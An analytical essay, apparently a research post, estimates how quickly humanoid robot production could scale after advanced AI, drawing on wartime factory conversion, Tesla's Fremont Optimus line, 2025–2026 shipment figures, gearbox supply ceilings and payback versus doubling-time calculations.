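Ford's Willow Run bomber plant also produced far less mass per square foot than a modern car plant. An empty B-24 weighed about 17 tonnes, so 8,000 of them over nearly three years come to roughly 10 kilograms per square foot a year, against 150 for the car plant. The comparison is rough because bombers are bulky and Ford was slow to get the plant going, but the result is much closer to the floor-space estimate for robots than to the estimate by mass.

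In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using Detroit's idle machines and know-how for war production. The decision to convert the whole car industry came only after Pearl Harbor, and an article in the archive file *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942) called it "tardy". In March 1942 Reuther and C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, debated whether the industry had converted as quickly as possible, according to a newspaper report in the same file. *Conversion*, a government pamphlet, strongly favored reuse but projected that existing machines and workers would supply only about $20 billion of the $40 billion of war production planned for 1942, and that new special-purpose plants would have to provide much of the rest.

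The government also took on most of the financial risk. According to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, it paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding and converting plants for aircraft production, and most of the necessary capacity was ready within a year of America entering the war. Much of that work had begun before then, so the conversion took more than a year in total.

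### Retooling times today

An American manufacturer can retool a whole car assembly plant in six to ten months, according to Denain and Rivière. Their main example is Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, which took eight to ten months to switch from petrol cars to electric ones. Building a new factory in Western countries usually takes more than two years, so conversion saves a lot of time there. Conversion saves little time in China, because companies can build a new factory in six to nine months. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after construction started.

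Ford's plant made cars before and after, however, so the closest real test of Shulman's premise is Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, where the company has replaced its Model S and Model X lines with one for Optimus. Tesla built the last of those cars in early May 2026. Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті* (2026) reports that Tesla took 46 days to dismantle the old lines. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *马斯克发布大合照* (2026) that the new equipment included production lines from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other components.

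Tesla reused the building and many of the people, much as Hudson had in 1942, but accounts differ on how much of the car supply chain carried over. Gasgoo's *Musk's Next Card* (2026) reported that the robot's batteries, motors and electronics came almost entirely from the existing supply chain for electric cars. But according to a transcript published by AllMind, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that "with Optimus, there is no supply chain" and that Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. The dozens of new component lines fit Musk's account better.

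Production started within months but is far below the target of a million robots a year. Output rose from a few dozen a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). Managers wanted the line to be able to make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000. In October Musk said that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line but would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). In December he said that large-scale production could come around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*). If Tesla meets that date, the change from cars to mass-produced robots will have taken about a year and a half, most of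 it after the new machinery arrived.

The delay comes largely from the robot itself. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla was still changing the hand, doubted the reliability of its custom gears and needed to make sure that robots would not wear out after a month. Suppliers were also struggling to maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla kept most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data, and those in its factories did specific programmed tasks under supervision. These robots count towards production figures, but they are not yet the general-purpose workers that Shulman had in mind.

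Fremont's targets of 1,000 and 20,000 robots a week happen to be close to the floor-space and mass estimates of what a car plant could make. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists about 50,500 vehicles under "other models" for the four quarters to March 2026. That category includes the Model S and Model X, but also the Cybertruck, which Tesla makes in Texas. A thousand robots a week would therefore be roughly one for every car the old lines made, close to the floor-space estimate. Twenty thousand a week would be at least 20 per car, slightly more than the 17 implied by mass. Tesla may have been running the old lines well below capacity, which would inflate the second ratio. Even so, a sustained 20,000 a week would be good evidence that a car plant can make many more robots than cars. Fremont now makes several hundred robots a week, so it has not yet clearly matched the output of the car lines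 it replaced.

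## How many robots could be built in the first few years

If AI learned to run robots well, the first useful ones would come from today's robot factories and their suppliers. Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots those factories made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
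| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which could not do much in a factory even with perfect software. Robot arms already do a lot of factory work, but their numbers are growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics expects yearly installations of industrial robots to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, about 7% a year.

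Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one, because companies buy quadrupeds for practical jobs such as inspecting and guarding sites. Chinese makers have also cut prices to more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Counts of humanoid robots differ a lot, even for past years. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia put 2025 shipments at about 13,000, including 4,200 from the Chinese company Unitree. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that Unitree's own prospectus gives more than 5,500, excluding its wheeled robots with two arms. Using Unitree's figure would close almost half of the gap between Omdia's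 total and Denain and Rivière's 16,000.

Estimates vary more widely for the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 shipments worldwide, while Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives over 22,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. Different definitions of a humanoid may explain some of the variation, but this last figure deserves some suspicion because it is about twice the others and comes from an organisation that promotes the industry.

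Following one firm's count over time is safer. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the last quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times Counterpoint's figure for 2025. Output would then be doubling about every seven months, only slightly slower than the six-month trend that Denain and Rivière called anomalous.

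### Shipments and announced capacity

Manufacturers announce far more robots than they deliver. By the end of 2025, UBTech, a Chinese company that sells mainly to car and electronics factories, could make more than 6,000 of its Walker S humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH 2025 "Report Card"*. Shenzhen Government Online's *UBTECH Robotics leads global market* (2026) reports that the company delivered 1,079 full-size humanoids that year. It delivered roughly another thousand in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Its managers expect to ship 5,000 Walker S robots in 2026, while KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* gives a production target of 10,000 full-size robots of all models.

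AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count. In July the company expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots over the year, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). AgiBot would have to ship at least 30,000 of those in the second half, but all manufacturers together shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter. AgiBot will probably fall short unless its figure includes other kinds of robot.

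American output is much smaller. Omdia put Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla at between 150 and 500 humanoids each in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. Tesla began early production at Fremont in 2026, but in its third-quarter report it left Optimus capacity blank and gave no figures for output, orders or revenue, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to make 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year in the US state of Georgia by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*.

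| Maker | Humanoids shipped in 2025 | Shipped in the first half of 2026 | Plan or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 9,700 | 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026 |
| Unitree | over 5,500 | over 7,000 | none found for humanoids alone |
| UBTech | 1,079 | about 1,000 | 10,000 made in 2026 |
| Tesla | 150 to 500 | not published | 1 million a year at Fremont, later 10 million in Texas |
| Figure AI | 150 to 500 | not published | none found |
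| Hyundai (Boston Dynamics) | not published | not published | 30,000 a year by 2028 |

The robots in this table also differ in size and price. Unitree's average humanoid sold for about $25,000 in 2025, down from $85,000 in 2023, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Its best seller, the G1, is a small model popular with laboratories and performers, so part of the fall probably reflects smaller robots rather than cheaper production. UBTech earned 590 million yuan from full-size humanoids and related services in the first half of 2026, according to UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. That is nearly $90,000 for each of about a thousand robots, which is closer to the price of a machine that might replace a factory worker and well above the $10,000 at which Todd expected demand to become enormous.

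### How many of them do useful work

According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. About 19% went to greeting, guiding or serving customers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. In 2025, the world's factories installed that many conventional industrial robots every two and a half days.

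The share going to industry had risen, but most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue. The company's founder, Wang Xingxing, says industrial use is still exploratory and consists mainly of trials at companies that want more automation (胡, 2026, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*).

In factories, humanoids mostly sort, carry and inspect. UBTech's robots pick items out of a pile, check that a kit of parts is complete, check charging connections and look for leaks in air conditioners. AgiBot says its robots on one production line separate good products from faulty ones with a 100% success rate. The claim is hard to judge without the number of products or the time each one took. Small failure rates matter on a production line because a robot that repeats a 30-second job and fails once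 in a hundred attempts will need help about every 50 minutes.

There are few published measurements of how fast these robots work. UBTech said in January 2026 that the Walker S2, then its latest model, was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a company profile by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. A robot working at half a person's speed could still match that person's daily output by working two shifts. But the figure covers only the jobs that UBTech has chosen for the robot, presumably the ones it does best. Airbus has agreed to buy some of the robots for aircraft assembly, but MERICS describes that work as early concept testing.

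Setting up robots for a new job also takes time. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first workstation running and then one to two weeks for each copy. A factory with hundreds of identical stations could therefore add robots quickly, but hundreds of different jobs would need far more engineering work. Shulman assumes that AI will remove most of this work.

Hyundai's schedule suggests what an experienced maker thinks its robots can do. The company says that Atlas can lift 110 pounds (50 kilograms) and learn most tasks in less than a day. Even so, it plans to start in 2028 with parts sequencing, putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. It expects Atlas to assemble components only by 2030. Assembly is the skill humanoids would need most to build other humanoids.

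Tesla plans to keep many of its first robots for training. Its cars collect driving data from their owners' trips, but no comparable fleet of robots exists, so Lambert reports that the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks. At several hundred a week, making 20,000 would take from about six months to more than a year.

### Why gearboxes run short first

To find which components would limit production, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number one robot needs. The result is the most robots that existing suppliers could support in a year if they sold to nobody else. The component with the lowest result limits how many robots can be built.

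The lowest results are for reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades the speed for enough turning force to lift a limb. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid is a fairly cheap design with simple hands. It has six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. It also has a dozen strain wave reducers, which are compact enough for wrists. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year:

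3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The supply of cycloidal reducers would also limit production to 500,000 humanoids (2 million reducers at four per robot), while the 12 million strain wave reducers would be enough for a million. The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025 and nine times the likely number for 2026, so reducers as a whole were not yet scarce. But reducer makers also have other customers, such as companies that make quadrupeds and industrial arms. If those customers bought half of the planetary reducers, the limit would fall to 250,000.

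Making more reducers would not be enough to build very large numbers of robots, because other parts would then run short. The last column follows from Denain and Rivière's ceilings.

| Component | Humanoids a year that present output allows | Growth in output needed for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 each | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10-fold |
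| Torque sensors, which measure turning force | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint position | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million | 4-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2-fold |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would not be a problem. A million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of the world's cameras.

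The ceilings in the table are probably too low, because public data on these components is patchy and Denain and Rivière may have missed some producers. Some robot makers also make their own components. Wang says Unitree makes hundreds of thousands of joint motors and modules a year, which a survey of independent suppliers could easily miss.

Dexterous hands, however, would lower the limit. According to Denain and Rivière, Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. They think such hands could triple the number of reducers in a robot, or more. Tripling would take their typical humanoid from 22 reducers to 66. If all 44 extra ones were strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56 of that type instead of 12, and the present output of 12 million would be enough for only 214,000 robots. If each of Optimus's roughly 100 hand actuators needed one, on top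 of those 12, the same output would be enough for about 107,000.

Existing suppliers might not manage even that, because finger joints need much smaller reducers than the ones they mostly make. But a designer can use cheaper gears in the fingers, or use simple grippers, which the company Physical Intelligence has used for precise work. So the number of robots that industry can make depends partly on the jobs they have to do. A robot that assembles other robots would probably need better hands than one that moves boxes.

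Reducers are hard to make, but much easier than chips, because they require precision in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese reducer makers have been expanding quickly and accepting lower profits than their Japanese rivals, and many are close to both their suppliers and the robot makers. Denain and Rivière regard a doubling of output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 as reasonable minimums. If demand jumped, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

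Rare-earth magnets could also limit production. Most robot motors contain them, but Denain and Rivière's list of ceilings includes only the finished motors, not the magnets. China makes most of the world's supply, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some types. A trade dispute could hold back Tesla and Hyundai in America while AgiBot and Unitree kept buying magnets in China.

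### Building and staffing the factories

New factories add another delay of two years or more in most Western countries. In China the delay is usually 10 to 12 months, and six to nine at best. These times include installing the machines, getting the process working and training the staff.

Tesla began building a new Optimus plant in Texas at the end of March 2026, and by September builders had finished most of the main steel frame and were pouring concrete floors, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026). The plant will probably take longer than the eight months Tesla needed to start production in Shanghai, although six months from cleared ground to steel frame is not slow for a building of its size.

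Tesla's long-term target for this plant is 10 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière calculate that this output would take the floor space of about 20 factories the size of Tesla's existing one in Texas. To meet its target, Tesla would have to use its space far more efficiently than they assume.

Finding workers is less of a problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that building those 20 factories would take about 40,000 people and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate for running them may be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with the same number of workers per square foot, plants for 10 million robots would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect large plants to need fewer people per square foot. Even 800,000 workers would be modest for an industry this important, and most of the jobs would not require advanced skills.

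### What could happen by 2030

Some market researchers expect steady growth without a sudden leap in ability. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and TechNode reports another firm's forecast of 500,000. Existing factories could supply almost enough reducers for that many robots.

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027. They assumed that humanoid output would have reached 200,000 a year by then. Recent shipments are consistent with that assumption. Shipments of 16,000 in a quarter equal a yearly rate of 64,000, which would reach about 230,000 by the end of 2027 if it doubled every nine months.

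They then made two estimates of annual output at the end of 2030. If production grew as it did in past wartime programmes, it would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids. Their estimate based on factories and components is lower. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the new factories open on time. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, especially with reducers, and probably robots with simple hands.

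These are yearly rates at the end of 2030, three years after the jump in demand. Denain and Rivière expect companies to spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of rapid growth. The doubling times below show how much difference this makes.

| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Multiple of 200,000 | Doubling time if growth starts in 2028 | Doubling time if growth starts in 2029 |
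|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 7.5 | 12.4 months | 8.3 months |
| 3 million | 15 | 9.2 months | 6.1 months |
| 5 million | 25 | 7.8 months | 5.2 months |
| 10 million | 50 | 6.4 months | 4.3 months |
| 15 million | 75 | 5.8 months | 3.9 months |

The lower range looks sound because it requires growth no faster than the humanoid industry has already achieved, though from a much larger base. Ten million looks optimistic because, if output stayed flat in 2028, it would then have to double every 4.3 months to reach that figure, faster than in any of the wartime programmes that Denain and Rivière studied.

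Output might not stay flat, however. UBTech had capacity for several times as many robots as it sold in 2025, and by October 2026 Tesla had installed most of a line meant to build a million robots a year. If other makers also have idle lines when demand jumps, they could raise output in 2028 without waiting for new buildings. Components would then run short sooner. Elon Musk said that output of Optimus, which has about 10,000 parts, would depend on the weakest link in the supply chain.

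A more serious difficulty is that quadrupeds and humanoids would compete for planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030. Their ceilings imply four planetary reducers in each, so these robots would need 32 to 60 million. Five to 10 million humanoids would need another 30 to 60 million. The total, 62 to 120 million, is 21 to 40 times present output, while they expect output to increase 10 to 30 times. Suppliers could perhaps make enough reducers for the lower end of both robot ranges, but not for the upper end of both.

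Robot arms could matter as much as humanoids in the early years. An arm on a wheeled base could do many factory jobs. Denain and Rivière think that a jump in demand could make output of established types of robot double every 10 to 16 months. If the world makes 650,000 arms a year at the end of 2027, that pace would bring output to between 3 and 8 million a year by the end of 2030. But arms and humanoids both need precision reducers, so the number of arms can't simply be added to the number of humanoids.

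The number of robots in service would also be smaller than the yearly rates suggest, because most of the growth comes at the end. Suppose output stays at 200,000 humanoids in 2028, then grows by a constant percentage to reach a rate of 10 million a year at the end of 2030. Manufacturers would make about 5 million humanoids in those three years, roughly the number of industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025. If the final rate were 1.5 million a year, they would make about 1.5 million.

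Robot labour and superhuman AI management could speed up production, but Denain and Rivière left them out of the estimates. They expect robot labour to matter only after the first few waves of production. By the end of 2030, even 1.5 million capable humanoids could fill all 800,000 jobs in plants that make 10 million robots a year. But if reducers were still scarce, the robots would be more useful in reducer plants.

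AI management could help earlier, when companies are still designing robots and building factories. It might find a design with fewer reducers, for example, or get a new production line working in weeks instead of months. Davidson and Hadshar allow for a two-to-fourfold gain from AI management. If that gain applied to the whole supply chain, production would rise from 5–10 million humanoids a year to 10–40 million. Shulman thought a converted car industry could make a billion a year, which is 25 to 100 times more.

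## Payback time and replication time

A robot that could do a factory worker's job around the clock would pay for itself quickly. Davidson and Hadshar start with an American manual labourer, who earns about $40,000 a year. Their robot works day and night, which triples this figure, and AI directs it as skilfully as a highly productive worker, which they think doubles it again. Humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 in their sources, and they assume $100,000:

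$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year = 0.42 years, or 5 months

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that labour is worth about $260,000, so the robot's payback time is six weeks. The two estimates differ almost entirely because of the robot's price. If Binder's robot cost $100,000, its payback time would be four and a half months.

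Neither calculation deducts the cost of electricity, repairs or computing. If running the AI cost $10 an hour, as Todd assumed for the early years, Binder's robot would take nine weeks to pay for itself instead of six.

The chips that run the AI could pay for themselves even sooner. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an AI doing $100-an-hour work all year would earn close to a million dollars. A $30,000 chip that could do that work would earn back its price in under two weeks.

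These figures are payback times, not doubling times. A payback time is how long a robot takes to earn the price of a second one, assuming a factory is ready to make it. When Shulman did similar calculations, Patel pointed out that they described a financial return, and Shulman agreed that the physical return would be different.

Suppose a million of Binder's robots are at work and factories can make 500,000 a year, about as many as the present supply of precision gearboxes allows. In a year the robots earn about $260 billion, enough to buy nearly nine million more, but the factories still deliver only 500,000. The rest of the money pushes up the prices of robots, gearboxes and factory space until somebody builds more factories.

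The economy in Binder's model, with its $30,000 robots, takes about a year to double, because robots make up only 1.4% of what it produces. The rest is mostly buildings, machinery, metals and other goods that also have to double. Individual industries can also replace their own equipment faster than the whole economy can double. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026), Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting what its suppliers need from it. Machine-tool makers take about four weeks and steelmakers less than three. On the same assumptions, the whole economy needs at least seven months to double, because each industry has to supply all the others as well as itself.

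### What happens when robot work gets cheaper

The payback calculations use wages from an economy where workers are scarce. As robots multiplied, their owners would compete for the same jobs, and the price of robot work would fall. The table shows how long a robot would take to earn back its price if it worked every hour of the year.

| Value of an hour's work | $30,000 robot | $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
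| $30 | 6 weeks | 4.6 months |
| $10 | 4 months | 14 months |
| $3 | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| $1 | 3.4 years | 11 years |

The price of robots would change too. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery at first, which would make physical goods more expensive. Later, when machines make most of the machines, goods would become extremely cheap. Payback time could therefore lengthen early on, because robots cost more and their work earns less, and might shorten again afterwards.

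However, cheaper labour would not slow the robots. A robot that fits 100 gearboxes an hour still fits 100 when the going rate for its work drops from $30 to $3. This is why Binder measures growth in physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP.

Payback time is more useful as a measure of the incentive to build robots. At today's wages, a buyer could pay nearly nine times Binder's price and still recover the money within a year. With returns that high, companies could afford to rush factory construction, provided they did so before robot work became cheap.

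### Paying for the new factories

The price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Shulman told Patel that a company might use a factory for ten years and its equipment for five, so it charges a fraction of the cost to each year's products. But for the whole industrial system to double in a year, it has to build a second factory in that time, so one year's output has to cover nearly all of the cost. Shulman therefore multiplied capital costs by ten.

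Davidson and Hadshar calculate the factor by which capital costs rise by dividing the period over which a company writes off its factory by the doubling time. If that period is ten years, capital costs rise tenfold when robots double every year and fivefold when they double every two years.

How much this matters depends on what share of a robot's price pays for buildings and machines, including those of the suppliers. Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate the share. If it is f, and T is the doubling time in years, their rule requires that

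$240,000 × T = $100,000 × (1 − f + 10f ÷ T)

The left side is what the robot earns in one doubling time. The right side is the cost of a new robot, including its full share of the cost of a new factory. Solving for T gives the following results, with Binder's robot for comparison.

| Share of the price that pays for buildings and machines | Davidson and Hadshar's robot | Binder's robot |
|---|---|---|
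| 0% | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 13 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 19 months | 9 months |
| 100% | 24 months | 13 months |

Even if capital makes up only 20% of the robot's price, the time rises from five months to more than a year. The price also matters less than before. Binder's robot pays for itself in about a quarter of the time that Davidson and Hadshar's needs, but when capital makes up the whole price, it takes about half as long as theirs.

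Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the correction stops mattering at a doubling time of about two years. They reason that a robot produces six times as much in two years as in five months, while capital costs rise only fivefold. Two years is actually 4.8 times as long as five months, so the calculation narrowly fails if capital makes up the whole price. It works if capital's share is any lower, so their conclusion stands.

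Shulman's tenfold increase is somewhat too high for an economy that keeps doubling. If the number of factories doubles every year, half of them are less than a year old, but the older half still produce. Binder shows in Part 4 that the average age of equipment is 1 divided by the continuous growth rate, or 1.44 years at one doubling a year. Spreading the cost over 1.44 years instead of ten raises the yearly charge about sevenfold.

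Builders could reduce the charge further by making factories less durable, since a plant that matters mostly for its first two years doesn't need a roof that lasts fifty. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder discussed why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. Part 4 applies the idea to solar panels that last one year instead of 25. It is unclear how much this would save on a gearbox plant, because precision machines need to be rigid and accurate even if they don't have to last long.

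### The cost of building in a hurry

A new factory usually takes one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar say that doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks, a 50-fold speed-up, and that this would be very expensive if possible at all. That would leave only one or two weeks per factory, which seems stricter than necessary, because the system could double in less time than it takes to finish a factory if it started enough factories early.

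Starting early has its own cost, because materials in an unfinished building produce nothing. If the economy doubles every year, a machine that waits a year before it starts work has missed a whole doubling, which in effect makes it twice as expensive. Binder takes the average wait as half the construction time, since builders add materials gradually. On that basis, waiting would raise the cost of a factory by these amounts:

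| Construction time | Extra cost if the economy doubles every year | Extra cost if it doubles every five months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 19% | 52% |
| 1 year | 41% | 130% |
| 2 years | 100% | 430% |

Tesla's Shanghai plant took about six months to build, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut construction time to between three and six months. The cost of waiting would then be modest at one doubling a year but substantial at one every five months. The table leaves out the extra cranes, spare parts and mistakes that come with rushed work, and Davidson and Hadshar give no figures for those either.

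### Savings from AI and mass production

Cheap cognitive labour would offset some of these costs. A robot's price includes the pay of engineers, managers, planners and buyers at the robot maker and its suppliers. Davidson and Hadshar say that if their pay makes up half of the cost, AI could halve the doubling time, from one to two years down to about a year or less.

They offer no evidence that AI would halve the cost, and halving it would not halve the doubling time if factories make up a large part of the cost. Suppose AI removes $50,000 of the $100,000 in the formula above. If the remaining $50,000 is all capital, the doubling time falls from 24 months to 17. If only half of it is capital, the doubling time falls to 13 months. "About a year" is still reasonable, but "or less" requires a small capital share or further savings.

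Shulman expected much larger savings. With better designs, mass production and no human cognitive labour, he thought a $50,000 robot might cost about $5,000 to make. Multiplying by ten to account for building new factories brings the cost back to $50,000, but the robot would still do work worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. At $200,000 a year, it would cover its cost in three months.

This result depends heavily on the tenfold saving. If costs fell only threefold, the robot would need ten months, and if they did not fall at all, it would need two and a half years. The savings from mass production would also take time. On Todd's experience curve, costs fall tenfold after about ten doublings of cumulative production. Savings on engineers and managers could come sooner.

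Factories without people would also need less equipment, which would lower the amount that has to double. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, Binder points out that companies would no longer have to pay for offices, driver's cabs, payroll systems or staff lunches.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin also suggested that a system as complicated as modern industry might need years to double, since bacteria take hours, insects about a week and people decades. Shulman accepted that more complex organisms double more slowly, but attributed this largely to the difficulty of finding food and, in people, to years of learning. Given unlimited feed, farm chickens grow far larger than wild adults in six weeks, and a trained AI can be copied without repeating its training. The point about learning is strong, but the chicken comparison is weaker because somebody else grows the feed,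 much as other companies make the parts for a robot factory.

### Comparing factories with what they produce

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on their other method, which Binder suggested. It compares the value of factories with their value added, which is their sales minus the cost of the materials, parts and energy they buy. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle produce its own equivalent in a year. If it adds $500 million a year, it would need two years.

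For American manufacturing in 2022, the calculation is

$5.4 trillion of capital ÷ $2.6 trillion of value added a year = about 2.1 years

The paper's summary inverts this ratio and the one for robot payback, though the worked examples in the text are correctly oriented. The text also gives both amounts in billions, but CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the official statistics, shows that the capital figure should be in trillions ($5.464 trillion in 2022).

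Strictly, 2.1 years is a payback time too. If manufacturers continuously reinvested all their output, the new machines would help to make more, and the stock would double in about 17 months. If a tenth of the machines also wore out each year, doubling would take about 22 months. The two effects nearly cancel, so the ratio still gives a fair estimate of the doubling time, about two years.

Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a small delay because the most ambitious projects are faster. Labour accounts for very roughly half of the cost of producing capital, so if robots cost as much as the workers they replaced, only half of the value added would be left for new factories, and the doubling time would rise to about four years. They expect robots to be cheaper than that, and they think running factories day and night would more than offset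 the remaining slowdown.

That last claim is plausible, but the margin may be small. American factories ran at 75.8% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization*. Using the idle capacity would raise output by about a third. The Federal Reserve defines capacity by a realistic work schedule, so night and weekend shifts could add more. In Binder's model, wartime-style working raises the growth rate by about 40%, and running every plant 168 hours a week raises it about 2.3-fold. Only the 2.3-fold increase would fully offset a doubling of costs, and it allows no time for maintenance. If robots were much cheaper than workers, though, the cost increase to offset would be smaller.

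The most important adjustment is the two-to-fourfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar allow for AI management, which shortens the method's estimate from about two years to between six and twelve months. This adjustment has the same weakness as their estimates for AI-guided workers.

### How far to trust the ratio

Price changes distort the second method less than they distort robot payback. Robot payback depends on wages and robot prices, which can move in opposite directions. A machine-tool factory uses machine tools to make machine tools, so if they become ten times cheaper, the value of its equipment and the value of its output fall together, and the ratio between them stays much the same.

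This works less well for manufacturing as a whole, because most factories don't make equipment and some, such as breweries, can't switch to making it. In 2022, producers of metals, machinery, vehicles, electronics and electrical goods held 37% of manufacturing capital, and makers of chemicals, food, drink and tobacco held another 37%. The $2.6 trillion therefore includes medicines and beer valued at today's prices, which partly reflect patents and brands.

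Counting only physical capital, such as buildings and machines, would instead shorten the calculated time. The capital figure is the official total for fixed assets, which also includes intellectual property such as research and software. That is probably one reason why chemical makers, a group that includes drug companies, hold over a quarter of the total.

The ratio also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. Value added excludes what manufacturers buy from these suppliers, so leaving them out matters only if they need a different amount of capital per dollar of value added. Power stations and mines typically need more than manufacturers do, which makes the ratio too low. If 30% of a new machine's value came from suppliers whose capital takes five years to produce its own value, and the other 70% from manufacturers at 2.1 years, the average would be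 about three years. Binder's calculation includes the suppliers and gives 1.2 years at current working hours, but it assumes an economy that has already shifted towards making machinery.

Davidson and Hadshar also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled in number about every two years, so a supply chain can expand that fast when demand is strong. But all three industries were small parts of the economy and could draw workers, metal and electricity from the rest of it. The robot industry could do the same at first, with converted factories and human help, which is why Davidson and Hadshar think the earliest doublings might be faster than they calculated.

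Their conclusions are inconsistent. The main text says that robots might initially double in "on the order of a year", and the summary of both methods gives about one year. The appendix lists reasons to expect an even shorter time but ends with "on the order of a few years", and the next calculation uses one year again. Going from 10 million robots to a billion would take less than seven years at one doubling a year, but about 20 years at one doubling every three years.

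A doubling time of one year is the better summary of the two calculations, but it assumes that AI makes factories much cheaper to build or much more productive. With round-the-clock work but without those gains, both methods give a doubling time closer to two years.

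## The maximum growth rate of a fully automated economy

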